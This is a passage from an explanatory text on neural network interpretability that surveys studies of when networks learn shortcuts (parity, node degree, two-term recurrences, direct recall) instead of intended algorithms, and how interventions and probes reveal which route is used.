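The full-trace network scored at least 99.7% in-distribution on all six. The conflict inputs have the same format, and the recursive network's scores show that they are solvable. Copying the signal would also give a perfect score in training. Together with the high shortcut rates, this is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the signal. However, with the sum of the last three results, at least 19% of its answers were neither right nor the shortcut's.

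Yang and colleagues also had to make the comparison fair. If the recursive network could work out z from its input, it could learn the same shortcut, so they excluded earlier versions with a reversible step. Squaring twice prevents the network from recovering z, because z⁴ mod 10 is 1 for z = 1, 3, 7 and 9. They also excluded versions in which the recursive network's input did not determine the right answer, since the network could then fail even without a shortcut.

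In these experiments the signal agreed with the answer on every training example, which is rarely guaranteed in natural data. The results show that such a network can take a shortcut even when its design allows the full computation, but we cannot infer from them how often this happens elsewhere.

### The parenthesis study

With only one network per construction, we also can't tell how much the result depends on chance. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on one task that two rules solve equally well. The input is a string of up to 40 parentheses, and the output is True or False. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols, and let n be the length of the string.

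- The counting rule answers True if o(n) = c(n).
- The nesting rule answers True if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that nothing closes before it opens.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `((()` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Conflict set only |

The simple result h is whether the totals match, and the rest, r, is whether the string ever closes too early. The nesting rule needs both, so h is a helper for it, while the counting rule uses only h. If nesting is the intended solution, counting is a shortcut, and no training example rules it out.

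Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four), and the setting of weight decay (three values), a training penalty that shrinks unneeded parameters. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy in-distribution. They then tested the models on 1,000 conflict strings, scored by the nesting rule, so a model that only counts gets 0% and one that applies the nesting rule perfectly gets 100%.

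The results fell into clusters. Sixty-six models scored 0%, 61 with one layer and five with three. Another 28, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three of these rejected every conflict string. Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or doesn't. That seems too strong a claim for all the models, since only 53% of them settled below 20% or above 80% during training.

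Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data could move a model's score on the conflict strings by more than 90 points. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this kind of variation as a reason not to treat one trained network as representative of others trained the same way. The result of a conflict test therefore applies only to the network tested, even if another has the same design, data and in-distribution score.

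#### A rule that appears only off-distribution

A third cluster, of 18 models, followed neither rule. They answered True if the conflict string began with an opening parenthesis and False otherwise. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the conflict strings begin with a closing parenthesis.

These models cannot have been using this rule in-distribution. It is right on every True string but only half of the False ones, so it would score about 75%, while the models scored at least 99%. They must have had another way of getting the training strings right, which no longer determined the answer on the conflict strings.

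Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is a "vestigial" circuit, one that helped early in training and that the network later learned to suppress on familiar inputs without removing it. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to prune unused parts. Every one-layer model with weight decay learned to count. Many one-layer models that learned to count also seem to have first gone through a stage of answering by the first symbol. These results fit the explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not isolate the circuit or track its suppression.

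#### Attention patterns and ablation

Li and colleagues also tested whether a network's internal activity on ordinary strings predicted how it would treat the conflict strings. In some attention heads, the final position attends mainly to the positions where closings outnumber openings, or mainly to the other positions. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% scored above 50% on the conflict strings. However, 32% of the models that scored above 50% had no such head.

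Yet the heads did not always contribute to the nesting rule. The researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on the conflict strings in models whose heads consistently picked out the early closings, but raised it in models whose heads switched between the two patterns depending on how the string ended. The switching heads were a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they interfered with it.

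The same ablation lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, its effects on the two kinds of data were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. Whatever the cause, finding that a component hardly matters on ordinary inputs reveals little about its role on conflict inputs, and vice versa.

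Li and colleagues found a milder version of this result on a second task, in which 79 language models turned statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. Moving the first such verb works on all the training sentences, but for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" it wrongly produces a question starting with "Doesn't". Heads that attended to the main verb again predicted which models would get this right, though less reliably. Ablating them changed the score by less than one point.

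### What each outcome licenses

The first-symbol models show why even a perfect match with a suspected rule leaves room for doubt. Other results have their own rival explanations.

| Result on conflict inputs | What it supports | What else could explain it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the shortcut's answer | The shortcut determines the answer on these inputs | A leftover circuit that has no effect in-distribution | Could the rule produce the in-distribution score? Do swaps on ordinary inputs agree? |
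| Scattered errors, or accuracy near guessing | The model cannot do these inputs as presented | Length, format or difficulty | Equally unusual inputs on which both accounts agree |
| Mostly right | The suspected shortcut does not determine the answer here | A different shortcut, or a default answer | Conflict inputs of another kind, with other right answers |

The format of the prompt can greatly affect scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave HANS and four other sets of sentence pairs to six language models that had not been trained to follow instructions. With no worked example in the prompt, the models did poorly on HANS and three of the other sets. Adding a single example improved their scores significantly. One example is unlikely to teach a model grammar, so the models probably did poorly in large part because the original prompt didn't make the task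 clear.

The overall score on HANS can also mislead because a model that guesses and a model that follows the crude rules, answering "yes" to nearly everything, would both score about 50%. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small model, scored 52.3%. It may have been doing either, and only separate scores for the two halves of HANS could show which. For the same reason, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) goes too far in treating a poor score on HANS as a sign that the model is probably using those rules. A score far below 50% on the half where the rules fail would be much better evidence.

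Success on these inputs can also mislead, because the network may have learned a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with examples from HANS, they left out certain sentence types to see whether it had learned more than the templates. In some cases it had. But when they left out pairs in which a passive first sentence implied the second, BERT got 0% of them right. The training data still contained many passives that did not imply the second sentence, and BERT had probably learned to answer "no" to all passives. If the test had included only passives where "no" was correct, BERT would have seemed to have overcome its original shortcut.

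The parenthesis study has a version of this problem, because the right answer to every conflict string is False. Li and colleagues note that models tend to answer False to these strings early in training, probably because the False examples are more varied. A model that answers False to anything unfamiliar would score 100% without checking the nesting. The researchers could not balance the set with True answers, since every properly nested string also has equal totals. But they could test whether the model still answers True to unusual strings that are properly nested.

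A model can also score well on conflict strings with a partial rule, such as checking that the totals match and that the string starts with `(` and ends with `)`. Of the 184,756 strings of length 20 with equal totals, 167,960 are not properly nested, and this rule wrongly accepts 31,824 of those. It would therefore score 81% on conflict strings of that length while ignoring the order of the symbols in between. There is no sign that any of the models used this rule, but it shows that random conflict inputs can be too easy. A better set would include many strings such as `())(()`, which a model can reject only by checking the order of the symbols in the middle.

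### Predicting errors from causal features

Nobody can build conflict inputs for every possible shortcut, and a deployed model will receive inputs whose right answers nobody has checked. The method by Huang and colleagues is meant for such cases. It inserts an internal value from an unfamiliar input into runs on familiar ones. They tested it on ten kinds of changed input, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024, and it predicted errors best on eight of them. The scores below are AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is guessing).

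| Task and change | Swapped causal value | Probe on causal value | Probe on other activity | Best confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, different currency | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.556 | 0.631 |
| Completing a name, different language | 0.997 | 0.806 | 0.541 | 0.767 |
| Facts about cities, different examples | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.837 | 0.739 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.770 |

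The two middle columns show results for the same kind of probe, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, and differ only in where the probe reads the activity. The probe did better in seven of the ten tests when it read a value that the model uses. This supports the idea that a feature with a causal role is more likely to stay informative when the inputs change. However, when the researchers reworded the sentences in the name task, the probe on other activity did better, with 0.749 against 0.665.

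The method depends on knowing what to look for. On multiple-choice exam questions, Huang and colleagues could model only the choice between options, which law and algebra questions share, and not the reasoning behind it. They found that the method had no clear advantage over the model's confidence on these questions. Results also depend on how the output is scored. In the currency test, the method scored 0.856 when it checked for yes or no, but 0.624 when it used the probabilities of the first words.

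Swapping some values in early layers strongly affected the answer, but those values were poor predictors of whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily, whether or not it answers correctly. A helper can therefore work correctly on an unfamiliar input while the computation that depends on it fails.

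## Parity as a helper, node degree as a shortcut: two controlled studies

Li and colleagues trained language models on a larger version of the toy case of three shuffled objects, and some of those models use parity as a helper. Networks that decide whether two points in a graph are connected can instead use each point's number of neighbours as a shortcut, which works on most random graphs but fails on very regular ones. Both tasks have a known exact solution that researchers can compare with a network's method.

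### Permutation tracking

Each input is a sequence of 100 permutations (rearrangements) of three or five objects, and the model must give the objects' current order after each one. Any permutation can occur, not just the two moves of the toy case. Li and colleagues generated a million sequences for each number of objects and set aside a tenth for analysis. Most of their experiments start from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers.

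Twelve layers are too few to apply 100 permutations one per layer, but enough for the pairwise method described earlier, which merges neighbours and then merges the results. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Position t starts with its own permutation, h(t, 0), and layer l computes

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where the dot means "apply the left one first". Position t therefore holds the combined effect of the last two permutations after one layer, the last four after two layers, and the last eight after three. Seven layers cover 128 permutations, which is enough.

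Take the sequence swap, rotate, rotate, swap, where "swap" exchanges the last two objects and "rotate" moves the first object to the back. Step by step, ABC becomes ACB, CBA, BAC and finally BCA. The associative algorithm gets there in two layers:

1. The first layer merges swap and rotate into "reverse the order" (ABC to CBA), and rotate and swap into "exchange the first two" (ABC to BAC).
2. The second layer merges these two results. Reversing ABC gives CBA, and exchanging its first two objects gives BCA.

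In the parity-associative algorithm, a few early layers compute the parity of the whole sequence, which only requires counting the odd permutations. In the example, the two swaps are odd and rotations are even, so the result is even and must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The remaining layers determine which of the three it is by merging neighbours as before.

Li and colleagues leave the details of this merging open, because different trained models seem to do it differently. The toy notation gives one way. If one stretch of the sequence has the result (p1, k1) and the next has (p2, k2), then together

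k = k1 + k2 if p1 = 0, and k = k1 − k2 if p1 = 1 (modulo 3).

The first half of the example gives CBA, or (1, 2), and the second half gives BAC, or (1, 1). So k is 2 − 1 = 1, and with even parity the answer is (0, 1), or BCA. As in model H, parity feeds this merging as well as the final answer.

### What parity alone can achieve

With three objects, a model that knows only the parity can be right a third of the time, like model S on balanced inputs. With five objects, there are 120 possible orders, 60 of each parity, so such a model would be right only 1.7% of the time. The models that Li and colleagues studied were at least 98% accurate up to a certain sequence length, so parity alone cannot have produced those answers.

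Some networks do stop at parity. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained much smaller transformers on the same kind of task. These networks gave the exact order for the first few permutations of a sequence. After that, when they got the parity right, they also got the order right 33.3% of the time for three objects and 1.65% for five, almost exactly as predicted for networks that track only parity. Of 108 small networks trained on five objects, 89 tracked only parity later in the sequence, and the other 19 matched no partial pattern.

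Zhang and Li also explain why parity is so easy to find. The parity of a sequence does not depend on the order of its permutations, and they prove that for sequences of three or more, everything else about the result does. A network that has learned only to count which permutations occurred can therefore always find the parity of the result, but nothing more about it.

### Evidence for the two algorithms

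To see how information moved through the models, Li and colleagues paired each sequence with a corrupted copy that differed only in the first permutation. They ran a model on the corrupted copy, restored the original activity in one layer at every position up to some point, and checked how far the answer moved back toward the original.

In some models, the stretch of activity that the researchers had to restore grew exponentially with depth. This fits the associative algorithm, in which information about the first permutation travels twice as far with each layer. Other models showed this pattern only when the original and the corrupted copy had the same final parity. When the parities differed, restoring activity in the middle of the network moved the answer only part of the way back to the original.

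In the example, the original sequence ends in BCA, or (0, 1). Changing its first swap to a rotation gives three rotations, which cancel out, and then a swap, so the corrupted copy ends in ACB, or (1, 0). Suppose the final position has already received the corrupted copy's parity but not its k. Restoring the earlier positions then supplies the original k but leaves the parity wrong, so the model answers (1, 1), or BAC. Li and colleagues confirmed that restoring activity in this region led to answers with the wrong parity.

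As with the parity swaps in the toy case, the mixed answer suggests that parity is a helper. If parity were a shortcut, restoring the earlier positions at that depth would have no effect. If it were an unused copy, the answer would return all the way to BCA.

The other evidence fits the same division:

| | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Fails, or works only at the last layer | Works from the early or middle layers |
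| Linear probe for the order | Improves roughly exponentially with depth | Improves roughly exponentially with depth |
| Highest parity-head score, three objects | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity-head score, five objects | 5.9% | 83.6% |
| Order of learning | Parity and order together | Parity first, then order |

A parity head is an attention head that attends mainly to odd permutations, as expected of a head that counts them. Its score is the percentage of sequence lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. In the parity-associative models, these heads appeared in the first few layers. At around the second layer of the three-object models, a probe for the full order assigned the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if only parity is known.

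Near the end of the network, the parity-associative models for three objects arranged the six orders like the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated even orders from odd ones, and the other two directions separated the orders into three pairs, much like the two rows and three columns of the table for the toy case. The pairings varied between models.

Li and colleagues stress that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, since a model could show all of them and still compute the answer in a way that nobody has proposed. Their interventions replaced all the activity at many positions at once, so they do not isolate the route that parity takes. For five objects, the part of the answer that parity leaves open is still poorly understood. The activity formed clusters by the position of one object, but the researchers could not separate all 120 orders this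 way. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, a 2026 paper that also trained transformers to combine permutations of five objects, found that the transformers learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length, so a single algorithm may be too simple a description of some of these networks.

### Why the parity models generalise worse

Both types of model are almost perfect up to a certain length and then get worse quickly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy first fell below 98%, both for the full answer and for its parity. The two lengths were equal in associative models. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the full answer did, and the full answer usually failed at shorter lengths than in associative models.

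On sequences between the two cutoffs, the model still computes parity correctly, but the later stage can no longer compute the rest of the answer. Li and colleagues suspect that this stage is brittle and may depend partly on memorised cases. The model's accuracy on shorter sequences rules out a parity shortcut, though an auditor who saw results only from the longer sequences might conclude that the model had relied on one all along.

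The difference appeared early when the researchers trained five models on gradually longer sequences. All five learned to handle 25 permutations perfectly, but at the next stage, with 50, the associative models extended what they had learned and the parity-associative models did not.

Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it. The type of model and its starting weights mattered more than its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly, pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, and Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. That last tendency may not be strong, because when Zhang and Li repeated the three-object training with a constant supply of new sequences, only one of three Pythia models trained from scratch learned parity first.

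Li and colleagues could also steer the choice with a preliminary task:

- Training a model to predict only the parity led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm afterwards. This worked even with pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one.
- Training a new model to predict the next item in sequences where certain permutations tended to occur together always led to the associative algorithm.
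- Predicting the next item in random sequences made no difference.

A model can therefore solve the task without computing parity as a separate step, and usually does so more robustly. Parity is still a helper in the models that use it.

### Graph connectivity

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. Two nodes are connected if a path of any length joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide whether each pair of nodes in a graph is connected. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present.

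The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of this kind, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other). A graph counted as correct only if the network got every pair right, so the networks may still have got most pairs right. Adding layers and adjusting the training settings did not fix the problem.

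The exact solution multiplies matrices. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge, a 1 for each node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. The entry for nodes i and j in A^m is the number of ways to get from i to j in m steps, where a step may stay in place. It is above zero exactly when the nodes are at most m edges apart. In a chain of four nodes, for example, the entry for the two ends is 0 in A² and 1 in A³.

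An attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, which turns A^m into A^(3m). One layer can compute A³, two layers A⁹, and L layers A^(3^L). Ye and colleagues call 3^L the model's capacity, which is the largest graph diameter it can handle. They define diameter as the largest number of steps between any two connected nodes.

They prove that this limit is exact for a simplified transformer with no negative weights, in which each layer appends its result to the activity instead of adding it. Such a network can solve every graph with diameter up to 3^L, but for any choice of weights there is a graph with diameter 3^L + 1 on which it fails. Trained networks behaved as predicted even without the restriction on weights. With two layers, they were at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers, the limit was 27.

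A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, so the two-layer network could have solved the two chains exactly. It had learned a different method instead.

#### The two channels

Ye and colleagues show that if a simplified network treats all node labels alike, its attention weights split into two parts. One part, the matrix-powering channel, can score a pair of nodes in the first layer by A·A, the number of two-step routes between them. The other part does not use information about which nodes are joined to which. It can score the pair by A·J·A, where J is a matrix of ones, which gives the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbours, here counting the node itself).

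Two small graphs show what goes wrong with the degree score:

| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Two-step routes | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triangle | Yes | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Different triangles | No | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Two ends of one three-node chain | Yes | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Middles of two separate three-node chains | No | 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

In the triangles, the degree score is the same for connected and unconnected pairs, and in the chains it is higher for the unconnected pair. But in a random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component, so the score often predicts whether two nodes are connected.

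Degree is a shortcut for connected pairs that are beyond the network's capacity. Matrix powering gives these pairs a score of zero, so only the degree channel can produce a "connected" answer. For closer pairs, the two channels add up, more like the voting in Model V than like Model S. Degrees alone could not have produced the near-perfect score on random graphs. These graphs often contain two nodes joined only to each other, which have the same degree as an end node in the large component, so a rule based on degree would have to treat all pairs of such nodes alike.

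#### How the training data decide

Both channels grow at the start of training, because many pairs are close together and either channel can help label them as connected. In a one-layer network, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the outcome depends on the mix of graphs. Training on graphs with separate components weakens the degree channel, because it labels unconnected nodes as connected. Training on connected pairs beyond the network's capacity strengthens it, because only the degree channel can label those pairs correctly.

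This suggests removing the hardest training examples as a remedy, though that may seem backwards. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer network only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the matrix-powering channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100%, and the degree channel never grew. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9 generalised to the separate chains, and its results on separate cliques also improved.

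The second result is more convincing, because the share of the weights is only an indirect measure of what determines the answers. Changing only the training graphs changed the network's answers on graphs unlike any in its training data. The filter could let through a few graphs beyond capacity without harm, as long as matrix powering kept roughly 90% of the weights. But filtering out too many graphs did cause harm. One-layer networks trained without graphs at the limit of their capacity learned to handle short chains but failed on longer ones.

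Later work suggests that even a network that does use matrix powering can retain some bias towards calling everything connected. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a network that applies a single layer repeatedly. They trained it with three repetitions on chains of four nodes and tested it on two chains of 16. It was perfect with six repetitions, missed connections with fewer, and reported false ones with many more. Each repetition triples the distance covered, but it also strengthens a bias towards giving every pair the same score. Training had introduced this bias to compensate for what three repetitions left unresolved.

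### The recurrence study

In the graph networks, the exact method and the degree rule compete from early in training. A study of number sequences shows that a network can also learn a simpler rule first and the intended one later. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained small transformers to continue sequences in which each number depends on the few before it, modulo 127. One rule adds the last three numbers:

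q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3)

Starting with 1, 2, 3, this gives 6, 11, 20, 37. The same rule also applied one step earlier, so q(t−2) + q(t−3) equals q(t−1) − q(t−4). Substituting this gives a rule with only two terms:

q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4)

For example, 2 × 20 − 3 = 37. The two-term rule is exact when the latest number is the sum of the three before it. It cannot predict the fourth number, because that would require a number before the first. It also fails if the latest number did not follow the original rule. After 5, 1, 2, 3, the original rule gives 6 but the two-term rule gives 1. If the intended solution is to add the last three numbers whatever came before, the two-term rule is a shortcut.

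Chen and colleagues call the number of predictions that the network has to make before the simpler rule becomes available its delay. For the rule above, the delay is 1. Other rules based on three earlier numbers have longer delays, and the delay largely determined what the networks learned:

| Delay | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | The simpler rule, with difficulty learning the original |
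| 5 or 7 | The simpler rule first, then the original |
| 9 or 13 | The original, with no earlier phase of using only the simpler rule |

This makes sense given how training is scored. When the delay is short, a network that has learned only the simpler rule gets nearly every prediction right, and its few early errors barely affect the score. A long delay leaves many predictions that require the original rule.

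The researchers tested this by giving the first prediction 40 times its usual weight in training. With this weighting, a network that had a simpler rule available after a delay of 1 used the original rule at every position they examined. The weighting also slowed learning at later positions, where the simpler rule would have been easier.

Accuracy shows whether a network can make the early predictions, but not which rule it uses later, when the original rule and a simpler one give the same answer. To find out, Chen and colleagues replaced the sequences with random numbers, so that no two rules would agree by design, and worked out which formula best matched the network's outputs. One network with a delay of 9 had been right at both early and later positions, but its outputs in this test matched the original rule at the early positions and the simpler one at the later positions.

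The same kind of substitution can spoil an experiment if nobody looks for it. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports withdrawing a measurement because a two-term rule had replaced the intended solution unnoticed in one of its tasks. It recommends looking for such identities in advance.

### What the simple result feeds, and when

Parity, node degree and the two-term rule are all easier to compute than the intended solution, and networks often learn them early. They differ in where their results go:

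| Simple result | Where it goes | What it gives without the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of the permutations | Into the choice of the final order, together with information that only the later merging supplies | The right order a third of the time for three objects, and one time in 60 for five |
| Product of node degrees | Into the score for "connected", alongside matrix powers that do not need it | Good guesses on random graphs, errors on separate chains and cliques |
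| Two-term combination | Straight into the next number | The right number once the sequence has followed the rule for long enough |

The order of learning does not distinguish these cases. The parity-associative models learn parity before the full order, and the later computation uses parity. A network can also learn the two-term rule before the original rule, but the original rule adds three numbers from the input and does not need the two-term result. An early skill may be a step towards a later one, or it may just be easier to learn. Only an intervention on the later network can show whether the later computation depends on the early skill.

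Even so, the sequence of stages can be quite regular. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained networks on algebra problems and found the same stages across different random starting points. The networks first learned to predict punctuation, then to copy facts they had been given, then to copy them with the two terms swapped. Last, they began to solve some problems that required combining several facts.

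Because of these stages, a conclusion about a sub-computation applies only to the checkpoint tested, meaning the copy of the network saved at one point in training. Early in training, a parity-associative model would get the parity of a long sequence right but not reliably the rest of the answer, and later it would use parity as a helper. A network learning a recurrence with a delay of 5 would get the first few predictions wrong at one checkpoint and right at another. In the graph networks, the degree channel's influence can rise and then fall.

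An early checkpoint also does not show what a network will learn next. Zhang and Li trained recurrent networks on permutations of five objects, and three of the networks first learned parity, which leaves 60 possible orders. They then narrowed the possibilities to 12 and later to 3. Two eventually solved the task almost perfectly, while the third was still choosing among three orders when training ended. A transformer trained on four objects made far less progress. After five million updates, it got parity right 99.67% of the time in the later part of the sequence, but when it did, it chose the correct order only 8.28% of the time, about one time in 12.

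## Models that use both routes, depending on the input

The graph networks in the previous section could connect nearby nodes by matrix powering, but only the degree rule could make them label distant nodes as connected. A single network, with one set of weights, can therefore reach some answers by a full computation and others by a shortcut. In the notation of the first section, with A and B as two groups of inputs,

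y = g(h(x), r(x)) if x is in A

y = f(h(x)) if x is in B.

Whether the sub-computation is a helper or a shortcut then depends on the input. To classify an input, an investigator keeps h fixed and changes r. The input belongs in A if some other value of r would change the answer, and trying only one value is not enough to rule this out. In model H, for example, holding the count k at 0 has no effect on an input whose k is already 0, but setting k to 1 changes the answer.

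### How an average hides a mixture

Suppose the two networks below both score the right answer 8 points above the next-best answer on every input. The mixed network depends on the full computation for 70% of inputs and uses a shortcut that happens to be right for the other 30%. The uniform network depends on the full computation to the same degree for every input. An investigator then removes the full computation from both.

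| | Mixed, 70% of inputs | Mixed, other 30% | Mixed, average | Uniform, every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead before removal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fall in the lead | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Lead after removal | −2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy after removal | 0% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The average fall is 7 points in both networks. An investigator who reports only that average would describe both networks as depending partly on the full computation for every input, which is false of every input in the mixed network. The falls on individual inputs distinguish the two networks, as does the accuracy after removal.

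Averaging can also affect which parts of a model an investigator finds. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task when the investigator ablates everything else. The usual methods score each connection on each example, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied such a method to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one.

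| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples looks like one mechanism that serves both tasks, but it is largely two separate mechanisms, because 55% of its connections were otherwise found only in the boxes circuit and 15% only in the addition circuit.

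A model can also use different mechanisms for different inputs within one task. Rai and his co-authors compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In the remaining seven, neither circuit worked for the other variant, and these pairs are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

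### Two-step questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for a division of this kind in tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one task, x is a film, f gives its director, and g gives the director's year of birth, so *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then to 1942. In other tasks, the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new x, and did not mention the steps. The model could compute f(x) and use it to get the answer, which would make f(x) a helper, or it could go straight from x to the answer without using f(x).

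Even when the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could do every step separately, it failed to solve the full problem in 20% to 100% of examples, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest.

To study the examples the model solved, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied its final output step to its activity at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. This ranks every token in the vocabulary as if the model had to answer at that layer. They scored each example by the reciprocal of the best rank that an intermediate result reached, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. A high score suggests the compositional route, because f(x) is visible on the way to the answer, while a low score suggests the direct route.

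Of the examples that the 3-billion-parameter model got right, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. This is slightly weaker evidence of two kinds of processing than it sounds, because only ranks 3 to 10 fall between those limits. The differences between tasks are better evidence. Nearly all examples of translating an opposite had a compositional signature, while nearly all those about a director's birth year had a direct one. Scores for adding 100 and doubling varied widely, so both kinds of processing occurred within that single task.

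Across tasks, the average strength of the compositional signature accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The signature was more closely related to the geometry of the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input and the output. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of x gives roughly the output embedding of the answer. The better such a shift fitted a task, the weaker the signature (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave r² values between 0.61 and 0.75. These figures are tentative, because the main one, 0.65, rests on twelve tasks and fell to 0.30 when the researchers used a different decoding technique.

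A model may not use a value that can be decoded from its activity, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran a causal check. They took two tasks with the same first step, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish and into German. They ran the German task on one word and copied the activity where the opposite was most visible into a Spanish run on another word. If that activity carries the opposite, the model's output should shift towards the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite, which was not the answer in either run.

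Copying the activity raised that answer's score only slightly, by 0.20 on average, and lowered the original answer's score by 0.95. The copied activity clearly mattered, but it mostly weakened the original answer. In two tasks about products and the companies that make them, the effect was larger for examples with a compositional signature than for those with a direct one, as expected if the signatures reflect different routes. In the arithmetic tasks, the copying mainly promoted the other run's own answer, so those results provide little evidence about the intermediate sum.

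### When no intermediate result is visible

A direct signature does not prove that f(x) is absent. The logit lens finds a value only if the model stores it in roughly the form it uses for output, and Khandelwal and Pavlick looked only for the first token of each name. The model could represent the director in another form or across several positions. Probes gave a similarly wrong result for the image transformer that counted shapes.

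Finding f(x) inside a model also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it to compute the full answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick found f(x) in many examples that the model got wrong, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest how this can happen. They trained small transformers on invented facts. Every fact appeared by itself in training, but only some also appeared inside two-step questions. The networks learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-step questions, but always failed if it had appeared only by itself.

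The failures came from the second step, not the first. Late in training, Zhang and colleagues could replace the activity that held the intermediate result with activity for the same result from a different fact, and the network still gave the right answer. When a network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers already retrieve the answer, so the upper layers need only pass it on. The upper layers had not learned to take an intermediate result as input and look up the second fact. Training just those layers to do this, without any further two-step questions, greatly improved performance.

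Sometimes the model gives the intermediate result as its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small language models on 20 two-step questions. The models knew nearly every separate fact, it reports, but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in the first phrasing. A typical error was to give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. On that input, the sub-computation that should feed the full solution determines the answer alone.

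The order in which results become decodable is also less informative than it seemed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer became decodable in Llama 3 (8B) at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate result at layer 5.6. A model that worked strictly step by step could not produce this order. Their decoder has the model write a short text about the activity being decoded. The text might mention the answer only because the answer is related to something else in that activity, but the order held after they filtered out suspect texts. They found no such reversal on two-step questions, so their result does not overturn Khandelwal and Pavlick's.

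Liu and colleagues think that a model recalls likely answers directly while also working through the steps, and that both influence the output. When they corrupted early activity at the end of the question, where direct recall would act, the damage was greater in the older and weaker GPT-J than in Llama 3. On this view, one input can use both routes at once, as in Model V, so a clean division between inputs is less likely.

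#### Direct recall and shortcuts

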